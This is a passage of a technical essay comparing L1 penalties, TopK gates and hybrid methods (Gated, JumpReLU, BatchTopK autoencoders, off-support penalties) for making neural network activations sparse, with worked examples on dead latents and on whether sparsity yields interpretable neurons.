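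Values of λ from different papers are often not comparable, because some researchers sum the absolute activations in the loss and others average them. Cetin and colleagues average over tokens, neurons and layers, and recommend a coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model has 28 layers of 5,632 neurons, so if the formula is taken as written, this equals a coefficient of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the sum of one token's activations across all layers. With averaging, doubling layer width also halves the pressure on each neuron unless λ doubles.

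The amount that the L1 penalty subtracts from each activation also depends on how the task loss is scaled. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* divides the squared error by d, the dimension of the vector that the autoencoder rebuilds, so the subtraction is λd/2 instead of λ/2. With the essay's λ = 0.002 and d = 512, that is 0.512, compared with 0.001 if the error were summed. If every activation in the data doubles, the subtraction stays the same size and removes half as large a share of each, which is why the Anthropic team rescaled its data.

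The effect of λ also depends on its schedule. The Anthropic team starts λ at zero and raises it to its final value over the first 5% of training. Cetin and colleagues tried a slower start, hoping to reduce the share of dead neurons, which was over 30% under their standard recipe. They trained for 5,000 steps with no penalty, then increased it over the next 5,000. Almost no neurons died, but an average of 108 were active at the end, compared with 29 in the standard run, even though the final λ was 15 times as high.

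Defenders of L1 can reply that tuning is a nuisance rather than a flaw in the method, because a researcher can run a sweep on one model and reuse the result. Cetin and colleagues tested eight L1 coefficients at 1.5 billion parameters and then applied 2 × 10⁻⁵ to models from 0.5 to 2 billion, where the average number of active neurons fell only from 39 to 24. That variation is acceptable if the aim is simply a sparse model.

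An L1 penalty is less satisfactory for comparisons with other methods at matched sparsity. Gao and colleagues compared autoencoders at 128 active latents per input. They could set a TopK autoencoder to exactly 128, but they had to estimate the L1 result by interpolating between runs with other numbers of active latents.

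## The case for a hard TopK gate

A TopK gate leaves the training loss alone and limits activity inside the network instead. If zᵢ is the output of neuron i before the gate, and τ is the k-th largest of these outputs in the layer, then

zᵢ = max(0, kᵢ · x)

aᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

Korznikov and colleagues place the gate after a ReLU, which makes k an upper limit. If only five neurons have positive values before the gate, only five are active, even with k = 8. This rarely matters in autoencoders. Gao and colleagues found that adding a ReLU to their gate made no visible difference to training, because the k largest values were almost always positive. Makhzani and Frey used no ReLU, so the selection was their network's only nonlinearity.

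### One forward and one backward pass

Suppose four neurons have outputs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 before the gate, and k = 2. The gate leaves the two largest values unchanged and sets the others to zero, so the layer's output is 5v₁ + 3v₂.

In the backward pass, g · vᵢ is the rate at which the loss would change with extra activation in neuron i. Suppose these rates are −0.2, 0.1, −0.6 and 0.3, and the gate keeps the first two neurons. For these, the derivative of aᵢ with respect to zᵢ is 1, so their keys receive the usual update. The first key moves towards the input and the second moves away from it. For the other two neurons, the derivative and the activation are both 0, so their weights don't change, even though extra activation in the third would have lowered the loss fastest.

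The gradient also doesn't account for changes in which neurons are selected. If a training step moves the third neuron ahead of the second, v₃ replaces v₂ in the output, and the loss can jump up or down, which the gradient computed before that step doesn't reflect.

### Closing the gate gradually

Silencing most of a layer from the first step can leave many units untrained, which is why Makhzani and Frey lowered k in stages. Takahashi and colleagues keep k fixed and fade out the units outside the top k:

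aᵢ = α zᵢ + (1 − α) mᵢ zᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 for the k largest units and 0 for the rest, and α falls linearly from 1 to 0. The two terms add up to zᵢ for a unit in the top k and to α zᵢ for any other unit. With k = 2 and α = 0.5, outputs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 become 5, 3, 0.5 and 0.25. The gradients of the units outside the top k shrink by the same factor, so these units learn more and more slowly until the gate closes.

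Takahashi and colleagues complete this annealing in the first 20% of training, or 4,000 of 20,000 steps. They reasoned that standard training settings suit dense models, so a model should start out dense. They write that annealing greatly improves convergence, but they published no comparison of runs with and without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Gradients for units outside the top k

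A straight-through estimator applies the gate in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if the gate were absent. The units the gate excludes therefore receive a gradient throughout training, whereas annealing gives them one only early on.

*Q-Sparse* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses this estimator in language models made sparse so that they are more efficient to run. The gates act on the inputs to the linear projections in both the attention and the MLP layers, so the ordinary gradient passes through many gates on its way to the earliest layers, and each one blocks part of it. In a 300-million-parameter model whose gates kept half of the entries, this gradient was far smaller in the bottom layers than in a dense model. The straight-through estimator largely preserved the gradient's size, and training without the estimator gave a significantly worse loss.

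Those gates are much less strict than one that keeps 8 of 8,192 neurons. A stricter gate blocks more of the gradient, so a remedy is more useful. But the gradient estimate also becomes less accurate, because it assigns gradients to many more units that had no effect on the output.

The straight-through estimator also weakens the argument that competition makes neurons specialise. In the earlier example of recipes, weather reports and football scores, neuron A's weights never changed because the gate always excluded it. With the estimator, its key could change on all three kinds of text. Keys would no longer reflect only the inputs on which their neurons were active.

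Ferrao and colleagues need an estimator for a different reason. Their gate ranks a separate set of scores, computed by learned gating weights, instead of the activations themselves. A score affects the output only by determining whether its unit stays on, and a small change in a score usually changes nothing. The gating weights would therefore receive no gradient at all. In the backward pass, Ferrao and colleagues replace the on-off choice with smooth weights:

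wᵢ = exp((sᵢ − c) / T) / [exp((s₁ − c) / T) + exp((s₂ − c) / T) + …]

Here sᵢ is the score of unit i, c is the midpoint between the k-th and the next largest score, and T is the gap between those two scores. With scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 and k = 2, both c and T equal 2, and the weights are about 0.62, 0.23, 0.08 and 0.07. The midpoint c cancels out of the formula and doesn't affect the weights. Because of T, the last unit inside the top k always has about 2.7 times the weight of the first unit outside it, however close or far apart their scores are. Excluded units still have some weight, so training can raise their scores.

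### A fixed count and an undivided loss

The main advantage of a TopK gate is that k sets the number of active units directly, so there is no L1 coefficient λ to tune. That number also stays fixed during training. When Wang and colleagues replaced their gate with ReLU, the share of zeros fell as training went on, whereas with the gate it stayed constant. They tested ReLU without an L1 penalty, so the result shows only that ReLU alone doesn't keep sparsity constant.

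A TopK gate also keeps the same number of activations in every layer, even when layers differ in activation scale. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applied a top-k rule to the neurons of trained language models and recorded the smallest activation it kept. In Qwen 3, a family of open models, this cutoff rose about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones, so a single threshold for the whole network would have been too strict in the early layers or too loose in the late ones.

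With a TopK gate, training minimises only the task loss, so the activations the gate keeps don't shrink. Scaling activations down and the next layer's weights up no longer helps either, because there is no penalty to lower.

Scale still affects which neurons the gate keeps, because it ranks them by activation rather than by how much they add to the output. A neuron with an activation of 5 and a value vector of length 0.1 outranks one with an activation of 3 and a value vector of length 1, although it contributes only a sixth as much. In an autoencoder, researchers can prevent this by giving every decoder vector the same length. Gao and colleagues describe this step as optional with TopK but found that it slightly reduced reconstruction error.

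"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" argues that the gate makes latents easier to interpret by removing weak activations, which often fit a latent's apparent meaning less well. The paper tests how well simple descriptions fit by using an automatic method that describes each latent with short token patterns, some with wildcards. With the same number of latents and a similar L0, the patterns captured over 1.5 times as large a share of a latent's activations in TopK autoencoders as in ReLU ones, with only slightly lower precision. This is encouraging, but such patterns can only describe latents that respond to particular strings of text.

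### Three inputs compared

A small calculation shows where the two methods differ. Assume that the task loss is squared error and that the units are independent, meaning each one's contribution can be judged separately. Let k = 2 and λ = 2, so L1 subtracts λ/2 = 1 from every activation and sets negative results to zero.

| Activations that serve the task | After TopK | After L1 | Squared error, TopK | Squared error, L1 |
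|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0.5 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 5, 4.8, 4.7, 0.1 | 5, 4.8, 0, 0 | 4, 3.8, 3.7, 0 | 22.10 | 3.01 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 1.22 |

On the first input, both methods select the same two units, but TopK is more accurate because it returns them at full strength. Supporters of TopK have this kind of input in mind. On the second, three units are almost equally important. TopK discards the one at 4.7 because it ranks a close third, while L1 keeps all three at slightly reduced strength. On the third, all the units are weak. TopK still keeps two of them, and L1 keeps none.

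L1 has the lower total error over the three inputs, 7.48 against 23.40, and uses five active units in total instead of six. But nearly all of TopK's error comes from the second input. TopK would do better on a dataset made up mostly of inputs like the first. The choice therefore depends partly on how much the number of useful units varies between inputs, which we can't learn from this calculation.

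Independence is a strong assumption. If the value vectors of the second and third units point in nearly the same direction, discarding the third loses much less, because a stronger second unit could replace most of the third's contribution. Interference between similar features can also make the gate select the wrong units.

Makhzani and Frey derived a condition under which this can't happen. Suppose an input is an exact sum of k decoder vectors of length 1, with strengths from z₁, the largest, down to z_k, the smallest. Let μ be the largest dot product, in absolute value, between any two vectors in the dictionary. If the encoder uses the same vectors as the decoder, the gate selects the correct units whenever

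k μ ≤ z_k / (2 z₁)

Overlap can lower the score of a correct unit to no less than z_k − kμz₁ and raise the score of an incorrect one to no more than kμz₁, so the gate is guaranteed to select the correct units if the first bound exceeds the second. With k = 2 and strengths of 5 and 3, this requires μ to be below 0.15. With k = 64 and equal strengths, μ must be below about 0.008. Two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03, so a large dictionary will almost certainly violate the second limit. The gate may still select well when the condition fails, but the guarantee doesn't cover dictionaries of the size that researchers use for language models.

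### What a fixed budget costs

When an input needs more than k units, the gate removes some that matter. When it needs fewer, the gate also keeps weak units, which an observer has to explain even though they contribute little. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using exactly k latents for every token is "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to limit the average number. Cetin and colleagues found that the number of active neurons varies widely between tokens under L1, which suggests that Gao and colleagues are right, at least if the extra neurons on difficult tokens are useful. Later methods relax the limit by applying it across many inputs, as BatchTopK does, or across layers, as in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026).

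A fixed budget also makes a neuron's activity harder to interpret in isolation, because whether a unit fires depends on the other units in the layer. In the table, a unit at 0.6 is active on the third input while a unit at 4.7 is inactive on the second. Under L1, a trained ReLU neuron's activation depends only on its own weights and the input, so if the neuron is silent, the input doesn't match its key. With a gate, a neuron can be silent even when the input matches its key well, because the input matches k other keys better. An explanation of the neuron should therefore mention its competitors, which can differ from one input to the next.

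The network can also become dependent on the k used in training. Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders and then varied how many latents the gate kept. Keeping slightly more than in training improved the reconstruction, but keeping many more made it substantially worse. They largely avoided this by training on the sum of the loss at k and one-eighth of the loss at 4k. The resulting autoencoder worked over a wide range of k but was slightly worse at the original k.

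### How units die

A unit that receives no gradient cannot learn, and if it never becomes active again, it wastes part of the layer. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens in a TopK autoencoder. Some latents have positive values before the ReLU on certain inputs but never rank among the k largest. Others have negative values on every input, so they would be inactive even without the gate. The latent's encoder weights receive no gradient in either case.

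An L1 penalty can kill units only in the second way, which it encourages by pushing their activations towards zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.5, and extra activation would lower the task loss at a rate of 1. Without a penalty, its key would move towards the input. With λ = 2, extra activation raises the total loss at a rate of 1, so the key moves away. If each step lowers the activation by 0.1, the neuron reaches zero on that input after five steps. Once this has happened on every input that used to activate the neuron, ReLU blocks the gradient, so the penalty stops pushing it down but the task loss can't revive it. Cetin and colleagues found more dead neurons at higher values of λ, as one would expect.

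Some latents are dead before training begins. Simon and colleagues trace this to activation vectors that have a large average. They give the example of a vector in which one entry is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on that entry receives a constant +10 and fires on everything. A latent with −0.01 receives −10 and never fires. Simon and colleagues measure the problem by the ratio γ of the size of the average vector to the size of the variation around it. For randomly initialised latents tested on 100,000 inputs, they derive

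share that ReLU always silences = Φ(−4.26 / γ)

share that never enters the top k ≈ Φ(t − 4.26 / γ)

where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below y, and t is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability k/n, for n latents. With γ = 5, k = 64 and n = 8,192, ReLU alone silences about 20% of the latents, but about 94% never enter the top 64. On such data, a hard gate starts training with far more dead units than ReLU does.

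However, latents that die because they never rank in the top k are easier to revive than latents silenced by ReLU. In synthetic data with γ = 20, the outranked latents recovered within about 200,000 training steps, because the activations of the latents that had always ranked in the top k gradually shrank and made room for others. The latents silenced by ReLU could not activate until the autoencoder's bias had learned the average vector, and some were still dead after 2 million steps.

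The direct solution is to begin training with the average already subtracted. On AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, this cut the share of latents that were dead at initialisation from 98% to under 5%. The problem is milder in language models. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried, and the worst cases were models of proteins, genomes and images. Because they studied autoencoders, their work doesn't establish how often neurons die for this reason inside a gated language model.

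### How researchers revive them

Researchers can reset dead units or give them a gradient artificially. Resetting them, called resampling, works with either kind of constraint. Every 1,000 steps, Korznikov and colleagues give new random weights to any neuron that has fired on fewer than 5 in a million tokens. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more targeted version for TopK autoencoders. For each dead latent, the method finds the input in the current batch with the largest reconstruction error and points the latent towards the part of that input the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The latent then has a good chance of entering the top k on similar inputs.

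An auxiliary loss, known as AuxK, uses the reconstruction error continuously. Gao and colleagues treat a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. On each input, they take the dead latents with the largest values, typically 512 of them, and use them to rebuild the error e that the active latents leave behind:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖², with e = x − x̂

Here x̂ is the normal reconstruction and ê is the dead latents' reconstruction of the error. The dead latents receive a gradient towards whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, while the normal reconstruction still uses only k latents. The auxiliary loss adds about 10% to the computation. Gao and colleagues also initialize each latent's encoder and decoder vectors in the same direction, and they attribute most of their reduction in dead latents to the two measures together. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026),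 which uses autoencoders to interpret medical search, adding the auxiliary loss cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216.

AuxK doesn't reach every dead latent. If the auxiliary path contains a ReLU, latents with negative values contribute nothing to ê and still get no gradient. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces that ReLU with a leaky version, which lets through a small fraction of each negative value. A synthetic test confirmed that these latents received a gradient, though that doesn't guarantee they learn anything useful. Simon and colleagues found that the ordinary ReLU version helps mainly by keeping live latents from falling below zero, not by reactivating those that started there.

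Dead latents can also start firing again without becoming very useful. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of tests on artificial data, some autoencoders with only about 15 active latents per input had latents that fired just often enough not to be completely dead, even with an auxiliary loss.

The auxiliary loss is also hard to transfer to a language model's own neurons. An autoencoder has a target vector, so the part its reconstruction misses is known exactly. An MLP inside a language model has no such target, only a prediction error at the end of the network. Researchers who put the TopK gate in the MLP can resample, anneal or use straight-through gradients instead.

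Neither method is clearly better at avoiding dead latents in autoencoders. When Gao and colleagues trained L1 autoencoders with resampling or a gradually increasing penalty, these had about as few dead latents as their TopK autoencoders, and sometimes fewer.

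## The case for combining hard selection with soft penalties

Limiting activity means controlling whether each unit fires on an input and how strongly. An L1 penalty controls both with a single subtraction, whereas a TopK gate controls only which units fire, but fixes how many do. If selection and strength are controlled separately, a network could use a hard rule to select units and apply a soft penalty where it doesn't distort magnitudes.

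### Learning a threshold for each latent

The Gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues splits the encoder in two. Let mᵢ = kᵢ · x be the match between the input and latent i. The latent's activation is then

aᵢ = max(0, rᵢmᵢ + cᵢ) if mᵢ + bᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

Training sets the scale rᵢ and the offsets bᵢ and cᵢ. The offset bᵢ affects only whether the latent fires, while rᵢ and cᵢ mainly determine its strength. If rᵢ = 1, cᵢ = 0 and bᵢ = −2, matches of 1, 2.5 and 5 become 0, 2.5 and 5. A ReLU that excluded the same weak match by subtracting 2 would return 0, 0.5 and 3.

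The on-off step has no useful gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the L1 penalty to the gate's score, mᵢ + bᵢ, whenever it is positive. The penalty shrinks the scores, but the final activation doesn't depend on their size. To teach the gate to detect useful features, they also reconstruct the input from these scores, using a frozen copy of the decoder so that the penalty doesn't influence the real one. Performance fell when they let this extra reconstruction update the real decoder, which supports separating the decision about whether a feature is active from the decision about how strong it is. The extra reconstruction increases the computation in a training step by up to 50%.

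Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as L1 autoencoders for similar reconstruction quality, and their activations didn't shrink. The evidence on interpretability was less clear. Raters who didn't know which method had produced a latent gave it 2 points if it was interpretable, 1 if it was maybe interpretable and 0 if it wasn't. Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

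*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) simplified the design. Its JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent a learned threshold θᵢ. Activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. The loss adds λ for each active latent, whatever its magnitude, so it penalises L0 directly.

The L0 penalty has no useful gradient on a single input. Its average over many inputs does, because raising the threshold slightly switches off a few activations just above it. Each of these lowers the penalty by λ but adds some reconstruction error, so the threshold should rise if the added error is smaller than λ and fall if it is larger. *Jumping Ahead* estimates this balance from the activations in a narrow window around the threshold. In the one-neuron case from the L1 section, the threshold settles at √λ.

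The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. All the other weights learn only to reconstruct the input, as they do under a TopK gate. λ still needs tuning, but *Jumping Ahead* describes a version that penalises the squared deviation of L0 from a chosen target.

On Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK ones at the same average L0, and better than Gated ones. Five raters judged 405 latents and found the three kinds similarly interpretable. However, the JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than the Gated ones did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, though they made up less than 0.06% of the total. *Jumping Ahead* suggests that a further change to the loss could reduce their number, possibly at the expense of reconstruction. An L1 penalty on the gate, as in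 Gated autoencoders, may therefore limit frequently firing latents better than simply limiting the number of active units does.

### Sharing a budget across a batch

BatchTopK (Bussmann et al.) keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs, instead of k for each input. With k = 2, it keeps the six largest activations across the three inputs from the previous section.

| Activations that serve the task | After TopK | After BatchTopK |
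|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0.5 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 |
| 5, 4.8, 4.7, 0.1 | 5, 4.8, 0, 0 | 5, 4.8, 4.7, 0 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Both methods use six active units, but the total squared error falls from 23.40 to 1.48. The third input loses all its activations because they are small compared with those of the other two. This keeps the total error low, but it would be a poor choice if the weak activations carried important information about that input.

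During training, which latents fire on an input depends on the rest of the batch. To remove this dependence after training, Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest activation kept in each of several batches and use the average as a fixed threshold. The result is a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold for all its latents.

Hard selection and soft penalties are mathematically related. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that fixing the number of active units for each input acts like a sparsity penalty whose weight varies by input, while fixing the total for a batch acts like a penalty with one weight for the whole batch. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives JumpReLU and TopK from an L0 penalty, and ReLU from an L1 penalty. In BatchTopK, the researcher sets the average number of active units and the threshold follows from it, whereas in JumpReLU the researcher sets the penalty weight λ, and both the thresholds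 and the average follow from that.

When Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, it used a single latent on some inputs and over 80 on others. Many of the inputs that used very few latents were the start-of-text marker, which carries little information. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average L0 on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test whether people could interpret the latents, but expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are similar.

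*SoftSAE* (2026) sets the number of active latents separately for each input and adds a soft penalty on the expected number. The penalty begins before that number reaches the budget. Without this margin, the autoencoders tended to use more latents at inference than intended.

### Penalising the units that TopK rejects

Gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders replace TopK's fixed per-input gate. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) keep the gate and add a penalty on the activations that enter it. To their knowledge, nobody had done this with a TopK autoencoder, since researchers adopted TopK largely to get rid of the L1 penalty.

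More than k latents can have positive values before the gate. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) counts active latents both before and after selection. The reconstruction loss ignores the values that the gate rejects, so it doesn't discourage a latent from responding moderately to many unrelated inputs, as long as at least k other latents have higher values on each of those inputs.

The off-support penalty of Jacquier and colleagues is λ times the sum of these rejected values. With outputs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 and k = 2, it is λ(1 + 0.5), and the two selected activations don't enter into it. In the notation of the earlier sections, a rejected unit with a positive value now receives the update

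Δkᵢ = −ηλx

so its key moves away from the input. Suppose a latent wins selection on recipes and also responds weakly to tax law, where others outrank it. The penalty gradually removes the weak response. If the latent wins selection on both, the penalty doesn't apply to either, so it can't separate two features that a latent represents strongly.

The ratio penalty divides the L1 norm of the activations by their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For activations of 5, 3, 1 and 0.5, this is 9.5 / 5.94, or about 1.6. The square of the ratio, about 2.6, is a rough count of how many units matter. It would be 4 if all four were equal and 1 if only one were active. Doubling every activation leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty doesn't favour smaller activations overall, but it does change their relative sizes. Here it pushes activations above about 3.7 up and the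 rest down, including the selected activation of 3.

### Why unused units need an exemption

Both penalties apply only to latents that the gate selects for at least one input in the current batch. Otherwise, the penalties would push down the values of a latent that is never selected, with no reconstruction gradient to push them back up, until the latent died.

Jacquier and colleagues tested this by removing the exemption. On embeddings from the vision model CLIP with k = 32, the off-support penalty left 933 of 8,192 latents dead on one dataset and 2,514 on another, compared with 25 and 40 with the exemption. They used only one random seed, but the differences are very large. The exemption mattered less at k = 128, where more latents are selected.

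The penalty's effect also depends on batch size. The batches held 2,048 images, so at k = 32 the gate selected the average latent eight times per batch. A latent for something that appears in one image in 10,000 would be exempt from the penalty in about four batches in five. In the rest, the penalty would apply to it on every image where it had a positive value but wasn't selected.

### What the penalties achieved

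Jacquier and colleagues trained autoencoders on the outputs of three fixed vision models: CLIP, SigLIP2 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images. They used two image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, and k values of 32, 64 and 128, which makes 18 configurations. Each result is an average over three seeds. Their monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another, giving more weight to stronger activations. These are the scores at k = 32:

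| Vision model and dataset | TopK alone | With off-support penalty | With ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| ViT, Open Images | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.265 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.416 | 0.445 | 0.425 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.536 | 0.546 | 0.538 |

The off-support penalty raised the monosemanticity score in all 18 configurations, by 0.008 to 0.128. Reconstruction barely changed. For the ViT on ImageNet at k = 32, the autoencoder explained 77.6% of the variance without a penalty and 78.0% with it. The ratio penalty raised this to 80.0%, but it usually improved monosemanticity less than the off-support penalty did, and on SigLIP2 it barely changed the score.

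Lowering k also makes latents more monosemantic, so it is a useful baseline for the off-support penalty. For CLIP on ImageNet, halving k from 64 to 32 raised the monosemanticity score from 0.464 to 0.498 but cut the explained variance from 82.4% to 77.5%. Adding the penalty at k = 64 raised the score to 0.505 without worsening reconstruction. On the ViT, halving k raised the score more than the penalty did but again worsened reconstruction.

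For SigLIP2 on Open Images at k = 64, the number of dead latents was 140 without either penalty, 83 with the off-support penalty and 254 with the ratio penalty. Jacquier and colleagues attribute the increase to the ratio penalty concentrating more of the activity in a few units, so that others are selected less often.

That concentration also has advantages. When the gate kept fewer latents at inference than in training, only the ratio penalty reduced the resulting error. A simple classifier also needed fewer latents to identify an image's class when the autoencoder was trained with that penalty. Both penalties largely removed the increase in error that TopK autoencoders show when the gate keeps *more* latents than in training.

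With an ordinary L1 penalty on both selected and rejected units, reconstruction deteriorated much faster as λ rose than with the off-support penalty, and monosemanticity peaked at a lower level. This is the most direct evidence for applying the soft penalty only to rejected units, so that it doesn't shrink the selected magnitudes.

### How far the result goes

Jacquier and colleagues conclude that hard and soft sparsity are complementary. That seems right for their autoencoders, but the consistency of the gains is less impressive than it looks because of how they chose λ. For each configuration, they picked the λ with the highest monosemanticity on validation images, provided reconstruction was no worse than without a penalty. Since a λ near zero reproduces plain TopK, this search was unlikely to return a result worse than TopK alone. The chosen values varied about 12-fold for the off-support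 penalty and 100-fold for the ratio penalty, which brings back the tuning that TopK was meant to avoid.

The size of the gains is better evidence because it was measured on separate test images. Scores also improved over a broad range of λ, and most of the gains persisted when training used one dataset and testing used the other.

The monosemanticity score has a weakness of its own, since it judges similarity with the same vision model whose outputs the autoencoder decomposes. A second measure avoids this by using ImageNet's labels, which played no part in choosing λ. For the ViT at k = 32, the average share of a latent's activating images that came from its most common class rose from 24% to 38% with the off-support penalty. For SigLIP2 it rose only from 29% to 31%. (A latent for dogs in general would score poorly here, because ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds.)

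All of this evidence comes from autoencoders trained on image embeddings, with one vector per image. It doesn't show that the penalties would help with language model activations, where features for common words and rare concepts fire at very different rates. Jacquier and colleagues also trained with each penalty separately and left combinations with BatchTopK to future work.

No published language model appears to have been trained with both a TopK gate and a soft penalty on its activations. Korznikov et al. and Takahashi et al. use a gate without a penalty, while Cetin et al. use an L1 penalty without a gate. *ProSparse* (2024) comes closest. It converts existing language models to ReLU, continues training them under a penalty that increases in stages, and then raises the activation threshold above zero to remove small values. That threshold is a hard cutoff, but unlike TopK, it doesn't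 rank neurons or fix how many are active.

The off-support penalty would be easy to add to a gated language model, because it needs only the activations before the gate and a record of which neurons the gate selected. Unlike the auxiliary loss for dead latents, it doesn't require a target vector. But it would reopen the rescaling loophole, which Jacquier and colleagues close by fixing the length of every decoder vector. The ratio penalty avoids this problem if all the neurons in a layer shrink together. Jacquier and colleagues also used the auxiliary loss throughout training, so a language model would need a substitute for it.

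## The case that sparse activity does not by itself make neurons interpretable

L1 penalties, TopK gates and their combinations all rest on the assumption that a unit that is rarely active will come to represent one thing. Some of the strongest evidence against this comes from Anthropic's interpretability team, which had itself proposed building models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues report that they tried several ways of making activations sparse during training, including an extreme version in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, because a single active neuron can't combine with others to represent something, but the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable. The team concluded that the approach was fundamentally unworkable for language models and turned to autoencoders.

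### The training loss can favour shared neurons

Their explanation starts from cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise, which is the logarithm of perplexity. If a model narrows the next token down to m equally likely candidates, its loss is ln m.

Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, which never occur together and each determine a different next token. If the neuron fires only on feature A, the model can't distinguish the other three, and its average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model can always narrow the next token to two possibilities, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The shared neuron gives better predictions, although there is no superposition.

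The same thing happens with two neurons and six features if at most one neuron can be active. The layer then has three possible states: the first neuron is active, the second is active, or both are silent. If m of the six features lead to the same state, they add (m/6) ln m to the loss.

| Features on neuron 1, on neuron 2 and on the silent state | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 4 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
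| 1, 2, 3 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

If each neuron represents one feature, the other four features share the silent state, and the loss is (4/6) ln 4 = 0.92. If each state represents two features, the loss is only ln 2 = 0.69, so training favours this arrangement, in which both neurons are polysemantic.

The average squared error, by contrast, is the same however the six features are divided among the three states. Suppose the model has to output 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. When m features share a state, its best output is 1/m for each of their tokens, which gives an error of 1 − 1/m. Those features therefore add (m − 1)/6 to the average error, and the total over the three states is (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5.

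When features occur with unequal frequencies, squared error can even be lower if a neuron is dedicated to one feature than if it is shared. In an example with one neuron and four features, one feature is present on 40% of inputs and the others on 20% each. The squared error is 0.40 if the neuron represents only the common feature and 0.47 if it also represents one of the others, while cross-entropy is 0.66 in both cases.

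Because of this difference, the argument applies only to language models trained under a constraint. Autoencoders learn to reconstruct activations with a squared-error loss, and Bricken and colleagues note that this avoids the problem.

### How far extra width helps

Supporters of sparse activity can reply that the example has too few neurons. If there are more neurons and still only one can be active, sharing soon stops being an advantage.

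| Neurons | Lowest loss with at most one feature per neuron | Lowest loss with sharing | Advantage of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With four neurons, two features have to share a state, and the loss is the same whether they share a neuron or the silent state. A fifth neuron lets every feature have its own state, and any sharing would then raise the loss.

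How wide is wide enough? In this kind of example, the loss equals the entropy of the features minus the entropy of the layer's states, so it is lowest when the states occur equally often. Suppose a neuron fires on a share p of inputs, the silent state covers a share s, and a feature without a neuron occurs on a share q. Assigning that feature to the neuron lowers the loss whenever

p + q < s

In a layer where each neuron fires on 0.1% of tokens, sharing neurons between features therefore stops helping only when the features without their own neuron together occur on about 0.1% of tokens or less. Language probably has a very long tail of rare features, so a real layer may never reach that point.

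The condition assumes that features never occur together and that only one neuron fires, so it doesn't directly apply to a layer with eight active neurons. Allowing more active neurons gives the network new ways to share neurons among features. Four neurons, two active at a time, form six pairs. Each of the six features can have its own pair, which brings the loss close to zero, but every neuron then fires on three features. Five neurons with one feature each would do equally well.

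Bricken and colleagues expect language models to represent more features polysemantically rather than fewer monosemantically. This is convincing for a layer of fixed width. The wide layers that supporters recommend reduce the pressure for features to share neurons, but probably don't eliminate it.

### Features that often occur together

Extra width helps less when features occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that latents in sparse autoencoders become polysemantic because features are often present at the same time, whether or not they are correlated. Even independent features often coincide if both are common.

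A sparsity limit rewards using one latent for features that occur together. Let features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1. When both features are present, separate latents for A and B would each have an activation of 1, so L0 and L1 would both be 2. A single latent that points midway between the two directions can rebuild the same input with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, which lowers L0 to 1 and L1 to 1.41. An L1 penalty and a TopK gate therefore both favour the merged latent on such inputs, even if the autoencoder has room for all three latents.

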